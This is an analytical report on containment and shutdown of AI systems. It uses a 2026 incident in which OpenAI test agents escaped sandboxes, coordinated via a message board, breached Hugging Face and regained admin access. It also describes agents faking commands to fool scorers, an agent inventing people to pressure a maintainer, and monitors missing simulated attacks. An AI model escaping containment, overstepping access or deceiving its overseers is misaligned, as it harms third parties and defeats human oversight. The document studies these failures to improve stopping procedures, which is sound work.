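Wijk and colleagues are a good source for the scale and pace of the attack, but their investigation had limits. They could not query the research model or search OpenAI's systems directly, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct the timing. They had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board, which was far too much to read themselves, so they left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

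Their investigation also excluded OpenAI's response and everything after 13 July. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the decision of 27 June and for the five and a half hours on 19 July. Its account also has gaps. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents.

### Where the time went

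The containment time depends on which alert counts as the first credible one. OpenAI began stopping the agents 5 hours 34 minutes after the 19 July alert and finished ten days after it. But it began 22 days after the 27 June alert, and the whole breach of Hugging Face happened during those 22 days. There is a good case for counting the June alert as the first, since responders traced it to the right test and found the message board.

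| Part of containment time | Alert of 27 June | Incident of 5 July | Alert of 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | One day after agents took control of the server | Nine days after | Eight days after the breach of Hugging Face began |
| Recognition | Responders found the message board but thought the run could continue | Leaders saw a compromised server and did not know about the message board | Responders linked the alert to ExploitGym |
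| Authority | On-call staff advised against stopping | No dispute reported | No dispute reported |
| Carrying out the stop | No stop | Server offline the same day; tests resumed on 7 July | Began after 5 h 34 min; complete on 29 July |

The longest delay was in detection. No alert at OpenAI revealed the attack on Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI reports that the monitoring it now uses, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but OpenAI had by then used the incident to improve its monitors, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

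The failure to recognise the danger on 27 June was probably the most serious, because halting the tests for a false alarm would have done little harm. OpenAI would have lost some computing time and received a test result late. When it interrupted the tests on 5 July, they resumed within about two days. Even a modest chance that the alarm was real would therefore have justified a halt. Showing the alert to more people might have helped, provided that any one of them could stop the run. If each person has a 40 percent chance of recognising such a danger, a single responder misses it 60 percent of the time, while three people judging independently all miss it 22 percent of the time.

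The restart on 7 July deserved more scrutiny than it seems to have received. The security team had closed the route the agents had used to take control of the server, but nobody in charge had asked why agents in separate sandboxes were cooperating. The agents found a new route to the internet within about a day. Kelp required more keyholders to restart its deposit pool than to pause it, and a similar rule at OpenAI might have brought in someone who knew about the message board.

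No vote delayed any of this. OpenAI's accounts mention no ballot, quorum or board decision before the first runs stopped, and on 27 June the on-call staff's advice was enough to let the run continue. Uncertainty about authority may still have caused delay, since staff were presumably less sure of their powers before OpenAI changed its procedures. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It also now expects responders to pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. But OpenAI has not broken down the 5 hours 34 minutes, so it is impossible to tell how much of that time responders spent finding somebody willing to give the order.

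Even a fairly slow vote would have fitted into that time. The nine-of-12 group in the earlier example needs 2 hours 32 minutes on average, so if it had begun voting when the alert came in, it would have finished at 14:35, eight minutes before the entry for the 956 secrets. In practice, the members would first have needed somebody to tell them what was happening, which is what took OpenAI so long. A vote after that would have added to the delay.

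The day of the week may have mattered more than any rule about authority. 27 June was a Saturday, and 5 July and 19 July were Sundays. The last alert came at 05:03 in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. OpenAI does not report where its responders were or whether the alert woke anyone, but a group whose members share a time zone is slowest at such times. The attack by agents on Hugging Face also took place mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a severe warning will now page somebody within minutes on any day.

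Hugging Face also had trouble recognising its intrusion. According to noze, several of the company's security tools picked up signs of it, but the alerts were ranked too low for anyone to connect them in time. When the company tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to install a freely available model on its own machines instead, and that model finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

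### Faster and slower failures

Automated systems can do damage much faster than OpenAI's agents did. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million after its trading software malfunctioned for 45 minutes. The software was not AI in today's sense. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. An old program on that server kept sending orders regardless of how many had already been filled, and made more than four million trades.

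Starting at 08:01, 89 minutes before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. Once trading began, the engineers tried to repair the software while it was running. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers malfunction too. The firm had no procedures for such an emergency.

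Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. At that rate, it would have lost $100 million in the ten minutes one person might take to respond, and about $340 million in the 33 minutes a group might take to collect three votes. A failure like this leaves no time for a vote, so Knight needed an automatic limit on its orders, or one person allowed to disconnect the system before anybody understood the fault.

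The GPT-4o failure in April 2025 was much slower. On Friday 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to this model, which then powered ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company watched how people used the model for two days before concluding on Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

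Most of that delay, too, was the time it took to recognise the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the formal tests looked good and users who tried the model seemed to like it. No single conversation looked like an emergency, and the harm came from small effects on a very large number of people. A committee might have weighed the testers' doubts against these results better than one person, and the few hours it needed would have mattered little.

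The other incidents of 2026 support the view that detection is the main problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar failure in the same month as OpenAI. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 test runs. In ten of them, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

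On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. But the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, and the alert came from general network monitoring because AISI had no live monitoring of the test itself. AISI was probably quicker than OpenAI partly because the alert came during working hours and pointed to a test the team already knew about.

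Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during testing. It had no alert and discovered this by reading old transcripts. Two of the three organisations had not noticed, according to Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026). Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for the disclosure but missed a fourth incident from January, which it found only in August, when it was already over.

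| Incident | Harm or misbehaviour before recognition | From alert or recognition to first stop | Until the stop was complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Unread emails for 89 minutes before trading | At most 45 minutes of trading | No further delay |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | About two days after full release | Hours, for a partial fix | About two more days |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | About seven months | No stop needed | – |
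| OpenAI, July 2026 | Eight days from the breach to the alert | 5 h 34 min | Ten more days |
| AISI, July 2026 | Up to three days | Within one hour | Within the same hour |

These cases are not a fair sample, because four of the five come from companies or institutes that chose to publish their own mistakes, and the three from 2026 happened in tests with safeguards off. OpenAI later found that the instructions and controls in its public ChatGPT product could make this kind of behaviour more than 100 times rarer. There may also be undiscovered incidents, which would make detection look even slower.

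### What carries over from DeFi

The DeFi evidence applies best to AI companies where it concerns how people behave. Responders at an AI company, like keyholders, sleep, doubt confusing alerts and hesitate to act alone. OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face for days, much as the theft from the Ronin bridge went unnoticed, and no voting rule could have shortened that delay. The waiting-time formula should also apply, with the same limits.

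Prepared stops were faster than improvised ones in both fields. Balancer's ready-made pause took about 20 minutes, while Arbitrum's council needed days to approve new code. OpenAI had no company-wide tool for stopping tests of a particular type and is now building one. Knight's engineers did the most damage when they tried to repair the system instead of stopping it.

Hugging Face could not shut down OpenAI's model, but it cut the agents' access to its own systems six days before OpenAI's alert. Similarly, in DeFi, Compound paused its own markets after the Kelp theft without waiting for Kelp. An outside organisation that can protect itself does not need anybody's vote to do so, but it has to notice the attack first.

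The incidents at OpenAI and AISI were also slow enough for a group of people to have prevented much of the harm, which was rarely true in DeFi. OpenAI's agents spent three days on the internet before they breached Hugging Face. A group that took several hours to agree could have stopped them on any of those days, if it had known what they were doing. Groups may have less time in future incidents. OpenAI expects future attackers to work faster and coordinate better, and Knight's losses show how quickly even simple software can do damage when it has direct access to a market.

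Elem and Talmon's cost formula can't be applied to the Hugging Face attack, because it needs a damage rate in dollars and nobody has published one. The agents reached five datasets of answers to the tests, along with source code and a large number of credentials. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The same credentials would have allowed much worse damage. For an incident like this, it makes more sense to ask which steps a stop would have prevented. A stop within two and a half hours of the alert on 19 July would probably have protected the 956 secrets. A stop after that, but within three and a half hours of the alert, would have come too late for the secrets but prevented the agent from taking control of the host machine.

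Stopping an AI system also usually takes more than one action. A DeFi pause is one transaction, and anyone can check on the blockchain whether it worked. In the first hours of 20 July alone, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. The responders were still finding versions of the model nine days later. The typical time of about 30 minutes that Elem and Talmon give for keyholders is therefore a poor guide to how long an AI company would need, even if its staff agreed at once. OpenAI's agents could also issue themselves new administrator credentials, so deleting one account would not have kept them out, just as pausing the lending pools did not keep out Radiant's attackers.

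Agents can also leave behind programs, keys and accounts that still work after the agents have stopped. OpenAI's agents left programs on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every few seconds. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access. In AISI's tests, later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had created. Shutting down one model would not have been enough in either case, so a vote to stop only that model would have been too narrow. OpenAI describes no case of an agent copying its own model to another company's machines, which would be much harder to contain than anything that happened in July.

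People deciding whether to stop an AI system may also have less reliable evidence than people responding to a blockchain attack. An attacker on a blockchain can deceive the signers, as the Radiant attacker did, but cannot erase the transaction. OpenAI's agents learned to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those they examined. All the examples they found were small tests, aimed at fooling the program that scored the agents' work rather than any person. The agents also discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning. If a future system hid its actions more carefully, every member of a group would see the same false record, and requiring more votes would provide little protection.

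The harm from a false halt varies much more in AI than in DeFi. Stopping an internal test harms almost nobody outside the company, so it is reasonable to let one person do it. Stopping a model that hospitals, banks or software companies have built into their services could interrupt all those services at once. OpenAI took a day to replace GPT-4o with an earlier version because it wanted to avoid such disruption, and it had a working version to go back to. If no safe replacement exists, those who order the stop must also decide which services can do without the model and for how long, which is much harder than judging whether an alert is real.

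## Can a company board stop an AI system in time?

OpenAI's staff began stopping its agents in July 2026 without any known vote by the directors. A company might be less willing to leave that decision to staff if hospitals and banks relied on the system. The company's board has the legal authority to decide, but most directors work part-time and meet only a few times a year. How quickly could they act in an emergency, and would the company carry out their decision?

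### How a board acts under Delaware law

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are all Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company or directs the people who do. Directors use this power as a group, by voting at a meeting or by signing a written consent. A single director has no authority to order a shutdown unless the board has delegated the decision.

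A board can meet by telephone, as long as everyone can hear everyone else. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the statute requires no advance notice. Many companies' bylaws do require it, commonly 24 or 48 hours. Directors can waive the notice, but a director whom nobody could reach in time might later challenge the result.

By default, more than half of the board's seats make a quorum, and a majority of the directors present decides. On a board of nine, five directors must attend, and three of those five can order a shutdown. Bylaws can lower the quorum to one-third of the seats, so three directors could hold the meeting and two could decide. Once the board has a quorum, a director who opposes the shutdown may hinder it more by attending than by staying away, unlike in a multisig. The shutdown needs three votes if five directors attend, but four if six attend.

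Nobody can vote on an absent director's behalf. ACC's *Board Governance in Times of Change and Disruption* (2025), a guide for company lawyers, cites a 1915 Delaware ruling in which the court reasoned that directors should benefit from each other's views as well as their votes.

A board can act by written consent instead of meeting, but every director has to sign. This works well for routine business. In an emergency, a single director who is on a long flight or would rather not decide can block it.

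The waiting-time formula gives a rough comparison of these routes. As before, suppose each person takes two hours on average to respond and is reachable with probability 0.8.

| Route | People needed | Average wait if all are reachable | Chance of reaching enough people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting of a nine-seat board, default quorum | 5 present, 3 voting yes | 1 h 29 min | 98% |
| The same board with the lowest quorum its bylaws can set | 3 present, 2 voting yes | 45 min | over 99.9% |
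| Written consent of the same board | All 9 | 5 h 39 min | 13% |
| Committee of four, default quorum | 3 present, 2 voting yes | 2 h 10 min | 82% |
| Any one of four authorised officers | 1 | 30 min | 99.8% |

These waits only cover getting people onto the call. Briefing them and discussing the evidence might take another hour, and a 24-hour notice period would take longer than all the other steps combined.

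The committee does worse than the full board because it has fewer people to call on. In nearly one emergency in five, it would fail to find three of its four members. If the board names two alternates to stand in for absent members, the chance of finding three people rises to 98 percent.

Resignations can also leave a board unable to act, because its quorum depends on the number of seats, including empty ones. In one Delaware case, the last remaining director of a three-seat board had granted himself 25 million shares and a salary of $150,000 a year. The court held that one director could not make a quorum and could not act alone by written consent either. A committee's quorum depends on the members still serving, so a committee might be able to act even after resignations had left the board without a quorum.

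A company board can arrange in advance for an AI system to be stopped quickly. It can give almost all of its powers to a committee, which can consist of one director, or it can authorise officers to stop the system. Directors can also sign a consent that takes effect if a particular event happens within the next 60 days. A board could agree to a conditional shutdown this way and renew it every two months, but every director would have to sign each time, and any of them could withdraw before the event. Authorising an officer would be simpler, and revoking that authority would normally take a majority vote.

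### Blocking a release and stopping a running system

Delaware law allows a company to stop an AI system within minutes if its directors have delegated the power to do so. At OpenAI, the directors' published powers mostly concern the slower decision of whether to release a new model.

A nonprofit controls the for-profit company that builds OpenAI's models, and the nonprofit's board has a Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI set up the committee in 2024, its members could only make recommendations to the full board, and they included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee later that year.

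In October 2025, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to its restructuring, and both obtained promises about the committee's powers in return. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require safety measures up to and including "halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds that a contract will give the committee an effective right of approval over the for-profit's actions on safety and security.

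Halting a release most naturally means keeping a product from the public. It may not cover withdrawing a model that customers already use, and a model in internal testing, like the one that attacked Hugging Face, has no release to halt. The right of approval may cover more, since running a dangerous test is arguably an action on safety. But OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the board resolution that gave the committee its powers, as Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics of the restructuring, pointed out in September.

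The committee's voting rule is unpublished too. The committee had four members in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025). If Delaware's default rules apply, three must attend, and two of those three can decide. But a nonprofit's charter can set different rules, so this is a guess.

The committee has used its power over releases. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He reported no resistance from the company. This is fairly good evidence that the committee can hold up a launch, although Kolter described requests rather than the orders that the agreements allow the committee to give. It is not much evidence about emergencies, because an unreleased product does no harm to the public while directors talk, so they can take as long as they need.

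Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders recommends safeguards, and the executives approve or reject its recommendations. The group can also recommend further tests before a release, but the executives make the final decision, subject to the committee's oversight. Either the executives or the committee can therefore block a release, which makes it less likely that one that should be stopped will go ahead. Only the executives and the staff they empower have clear authority over a system that is already running.

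OpenAI's for-profit directors must also ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security. In Sah and Stiglitz's formula, this removes shareholders' losses from the harm of a false halt, which lowers β. Directors who follow the rule should therefore require fewer votes for a halt. They could still count the harm to a hospital that lost its software.

Anthropic leaves more to its executives. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since revised, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether to go ahead with a model that may have dangerous capabilities. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, but don't need approval from either. The Trust can elect and remove directors, eventually a majority of them. It could stop a model only by choosing directors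 who would order it stopped, which would probably take days at least. The same policy committed Anthropic to rehearsing emergencies, including cutting off access to a model already in use. Such rehearsals would probably save more time than changing the Trust's powers.

Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework gives internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council, the job of approving a response plan when tests suggest a model is nearing a dangerous level of ability. The framework has no quorum, voting threshold or deadline for an emergency stop.

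| Person or body | Blocking a release | Stopping a running system | How the decision works |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can require it | Unclear | Voting rule unpublished |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | No clear power | Executives accept or reject its advice |
| OpenAI's staff on call | No power | Expected to pause research activity after a severe alert | No vote |
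| Anthropic's chief executive and safety officer (2025 policy) | Decide | Can pause training | Joint decision, shared with the board and Trust |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Indirect | Indirect | Elects and removes directors |
| Google DeepMind's councils (2025 framework) | Approve response plans | Unclear | No voting rule in the framework |

OpenAI can make large decisions quickly when it has a procedure for them. On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, it concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was developing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one stage of training for its latest models for two weeks. It had also put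 its largest planned training run on hold. Both halts were expensive, but neither had to happen within the hour, so they are the kind of decision a board committee could make. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee made them.

### When a valid vote fails

A board can follow every rule and still see its decision reversed. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Other investors also pressed for Altman's return. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement to bring him back. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

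Nobody showed that the vote was invalid. A law firm later reviewed the decision and found that the directors had acted within their discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The firm also found that they had acted hastily, without warning the main people affected or holding a full inquiry. The directors gave the public very little explanation, and most of the staff never accepted the decision.

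Comparing a shutdown to the replacement of a chief executive probably makes a short shutdown look harder than it would be. A new chief executive needs months of cooperation from almost everybody, while a pause of a few hours needs a few engineers and can achieve its purpose before people object. A shutdown lasting weeks would be more like the events of 2023, because employees with valuable shares would see the company losing money and rivals could offer them jobs. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's models and ran them in its own data centres, so OpenAI's directors could not have been sure of stopping every copy.

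Directors can also lose control when nobody asks for their approval. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major new models before release. In 2022, according to later press reports, Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 with users in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test publicly in 2024, and Microsoft at first disputed his account. If the reports are right, a faster vote or a lower voting threshold would not have prevented the test.

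In DeFi, a multisig's software enforces its approval threshold, whereas a company's approval rule usually depends on people choosing to follow it. A board that wants its vote to be binding also needs a technical control, such as computers configured to run a new model only after an approval is recorded. For an emergency stop, it needs a control that lets the right people halt the model without anyone else's help.

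### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave on-call staff the first decision in an emergency. Its monitoring begins with detectors that check a model's internal activity as it produces each token, a word or piece of a word. The detectors pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects worrying activity.

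If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. Paged staff can end the experiment at once. If they can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Stopping is therefore the default and doesn't require a vote, and the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to keep the system running.

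The change in the burden of proof matters at least as much as the time limit. After the alert of 27 June, staff let the test continue even though they had confirmed the alarm was real. Under the new rule, staff should pause a test in that situation, even if they think the behaviour is harmless. US Representative Casar (2026) complained to Altman that OpenAI let its evaluations continue after this alert and another on 5 July. The new rule addresses that complaint if the system would rate such an alert as severe. A 30-minute limit does not help when an alert pages nobody, as happened at Hugging Face.

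OpenAI has also made the stop itself much faster. In November 2026 it introduced a central system that tracks the models running in its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If OpenAI meets all its targets, the whole process takes about an hour from when the monitors pick up the activity, nearly all of it for alerting people and letting them investigate. On 19 July, the stop began more than five and a half hours after the alert.

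Halting a model's output does not remove programs and accounts that its agents have already created. Control Room covers OpenAI's research computers, not the products its customers use. Pausing ChatGPT on an unproven alarm would disrupt a very large number of people, so a 30-minute default might be far too cautious for those products.

People on call can fail to answer a page. If one person from each of the three teams is paged, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of responding, all three will miss only one page in a thousand. But a broken paging system would make them all miss it. OpenAI is therefore working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages do not respond quickly.

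In a letter to two members of Congress, OpenAI said it was working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, although The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) notes that the process requires people for now. Some automatic stops already exist. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on measures OpenAI announced on 18 November, training work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Model output also stops automatically if Control Room fails.

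Automation saves the half-hour that human judgement takes, but only when the monitor detects something. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* gives figures for a monitor at Anthropic, which has concentrated on testing detection. Anthropic designed 40 simulated attacks and ran its monitor on each of them ten times. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. If an automatic shutdown had depended on that monitor, half of the attacks would never have triggered it. Anthropic made these cases difficult on purpose, and OpenAI's monitor is a different system, so the figures are more a reason for caution than an estimate of how often OpenAI's monitor would miss an attack.

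The arrangement also requires ongoing monitoring, which OpenAI estimates takes computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use to run. False halts are another drawback, and OpenAI has not published how many its rule has caused.

Under the rule, the research team also helps decide whether an alarm is false, though its members may want the work to continue because they are waiting for the results. OpenAI would reduce this problem if it let any one of the three teams insist on a pause. It has promised clearer rules on authority, but these were still unfinished in August, so outsiders cannot tell what happens when the teams disagree.

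### Should directors vote on shutdowns?

The attorneys general's agreements reflect one proposal for a board-level shutdown vote, in which a committee of the nonprofit can overrule the executives. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to make the committee more independent and its use of this power more open by naming a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, giving the committee whatever staff it needs, and publishing when and how the committee has used its authority.

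It also raises the question of how OpenAI would carry out a promise in its charter. If a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people can) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. That would end a whole line of development, possibly for good. Directors would have weeks to consider the decision, and it is hard to see how an engineer on call could have the authority to make it.

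The case for a board vote is strongest for decisions like this one and for withdrawing a widely used product. Executives whose pay and reputation depend on the product have reasons to doubt an alarm. Directors can weigh the harm a shutdown would do to users against the danger of leaving the system running, and a vote makes clear who is responsible. Directors need not be engineers to decide, because Delaware law protects them when they rely in good faith on information from the company's officers.

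Relying on officers is also a weakness. If every director hears the same briefing from the same executive, their votes are not independent, and nine directors may be little better than one. In 2026, Not For Private Gain could not even establish whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier containment failures before the July breach. The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they had their own staff.

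Conflicts of interest could be just as serious. In September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the for-profit's board. Two directors who joined that summer run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers, so voting to withdraw a model might interrupt their own businesses. Excluding them from such votes would remove the conflict but leave fewer people to make a quorum.

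The main objection to requiring a vote in an emergency is that it is slow. On the assumptions above, assembling three members of a four-person committee takes 2 hours 10 minutes, more than four times the 30 minutes OpenAI gives its staff to dismiss an alarm. Requiring a vote before the first pause would lose most of the benefit of the 30-minute rule.

Delaying a restart for a vote would do much less harm than delaying a shutdown. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and waiting a few more hours would have made almost no difference to them. But directors could have made a better decision only if somebody had told them about the agents' message board.

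## What would government and international shutdown powers add?

A company's engineers can nearly always stop its AI system sooner than a government could, but they may not want to. A government can order a halt against the company's wishes, and can consider harm to people who are neither customers nor shareholders. But it tends to learn of a danger later than the company does, and its officials may have political reasons for wanting a product off the market. The United States faced both problems in the summer of 2026, when it had no law specifically for stopping AI systems.

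### A shutdown by export control

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order that barred it from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department used its power over exports, and the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown at 12:25 the next morning, so it took about seven hours at most.

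The evidence behind the order seems thin. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, so its account can't settle whether this was a false halt, but nobody has pointed to any harm that the order prevented.

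The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Restoring access took much longer than cutting it off, as with the ether that Arbitrum's council froze. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

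One department could issue the order without a hearing or published criteria, which made it fast but also open to abuse. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts, and Kahn reports that some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had provoked the order by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release widely. Requiring a second department to agree would have made a purely political order harder to issue. It might have added a few hours, but the delay would have done little damage because nobody had identified an attack in progress.

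### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would create a dedicated shutdown power. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would instead give the decision to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

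The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but does not need their consent. The approval threshold is therefore one, and the secretary alone can also block a shutdown. Consultation still takes time. If each of the four officials took an average of two hours to respond, as in the earlier examples, hearing from all of them would take 4 hours 10 minutes on average. If each were reachable with probability 0.8, all four would be reachable only 41 percent of the time. Senior officials have deputies and duty officers, so the real odds should be much better, but the bill has no rule for when one of them can't be reached.

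The power begins only once the secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
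- it escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Waiting for $100 million of damage would often mean waiting too long. At its average rate of loss, Knight Capital lost that much in about ten minutes. The other three kinds of incident require no damage, so the secretary could sometimes act before anybody got hurt. For example, a model that hid its abilities from a monitor would already have caused a covered incident. But the emergency power requires an incident, so the secretary could not stop a model just because tests suggested that it might later do something terrible. The bill mentions credible risk only where it describes the controls that companies might have to build, although Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised it for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a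 credible risk of catastrophic harm".

The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and can range from suspending particular accounts or patterns of use to shutting the system down. The rules for companies may also require them to prepare milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version. Such measures reduce the harm from a false halt. In June, for instance, blocking only the technique that worried the government would have left most of Fable 5's users unaffected.

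A company that receives an order must, as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, warn users and confirm that it has complied. The secretary then checks compliance by audit or inspection and reports to Congress. The bill doesn't set a deadline in hours for any of these steps.

A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal, so this step takes at most a week. The company can also challenge the order within 60 days in the District of Columbia Circuit, a federal appeals court. The court could presumably suspend the order while it considered the case, but it would have no deadline for deciding.

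This is a sensible arrangement for the first few days. A company can't delay the stop by appealing, and a mistaken order can in principle end within hours if the secretary accepts the objection. But the secretary who gave the order also does the first review, and no second official has to agree. Orders also don't expire, so if the secretary does nothing after the first week, the system stays off until a court intervenes, and the company has to bring the case.

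A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. The smallest company the bill covers earns $500 million a year from its technology, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would ruin it. But a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a model would lose less by paying the maximum fine than by switching the model off. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to go to court, and a court order would be much harder to ignore than a fine.

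### Would it have reached the July breach?

The bill may not cover the attack on Hugging Face, even though Lieu's office presents it as an answer to that attack. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning outside deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concludes that the law would not cover the breach at all, while TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* says only that it may not qualify.

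The cautious reading is better. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and a secretary could argue that the agents left that environment when they broke into another company's servers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and ExploitGym, with its set tasks, was clearly structured. OpenAI could have argued this in court and might well have won.

The timing of the draft probably explains the gap. The posted text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). The sponsors presumably excluded tests so that companies could provoke bad behaviour in the laboratory without risking a shutdown order. They kept the exclusion when they introduced the bill, two days after OpenAI's admission.

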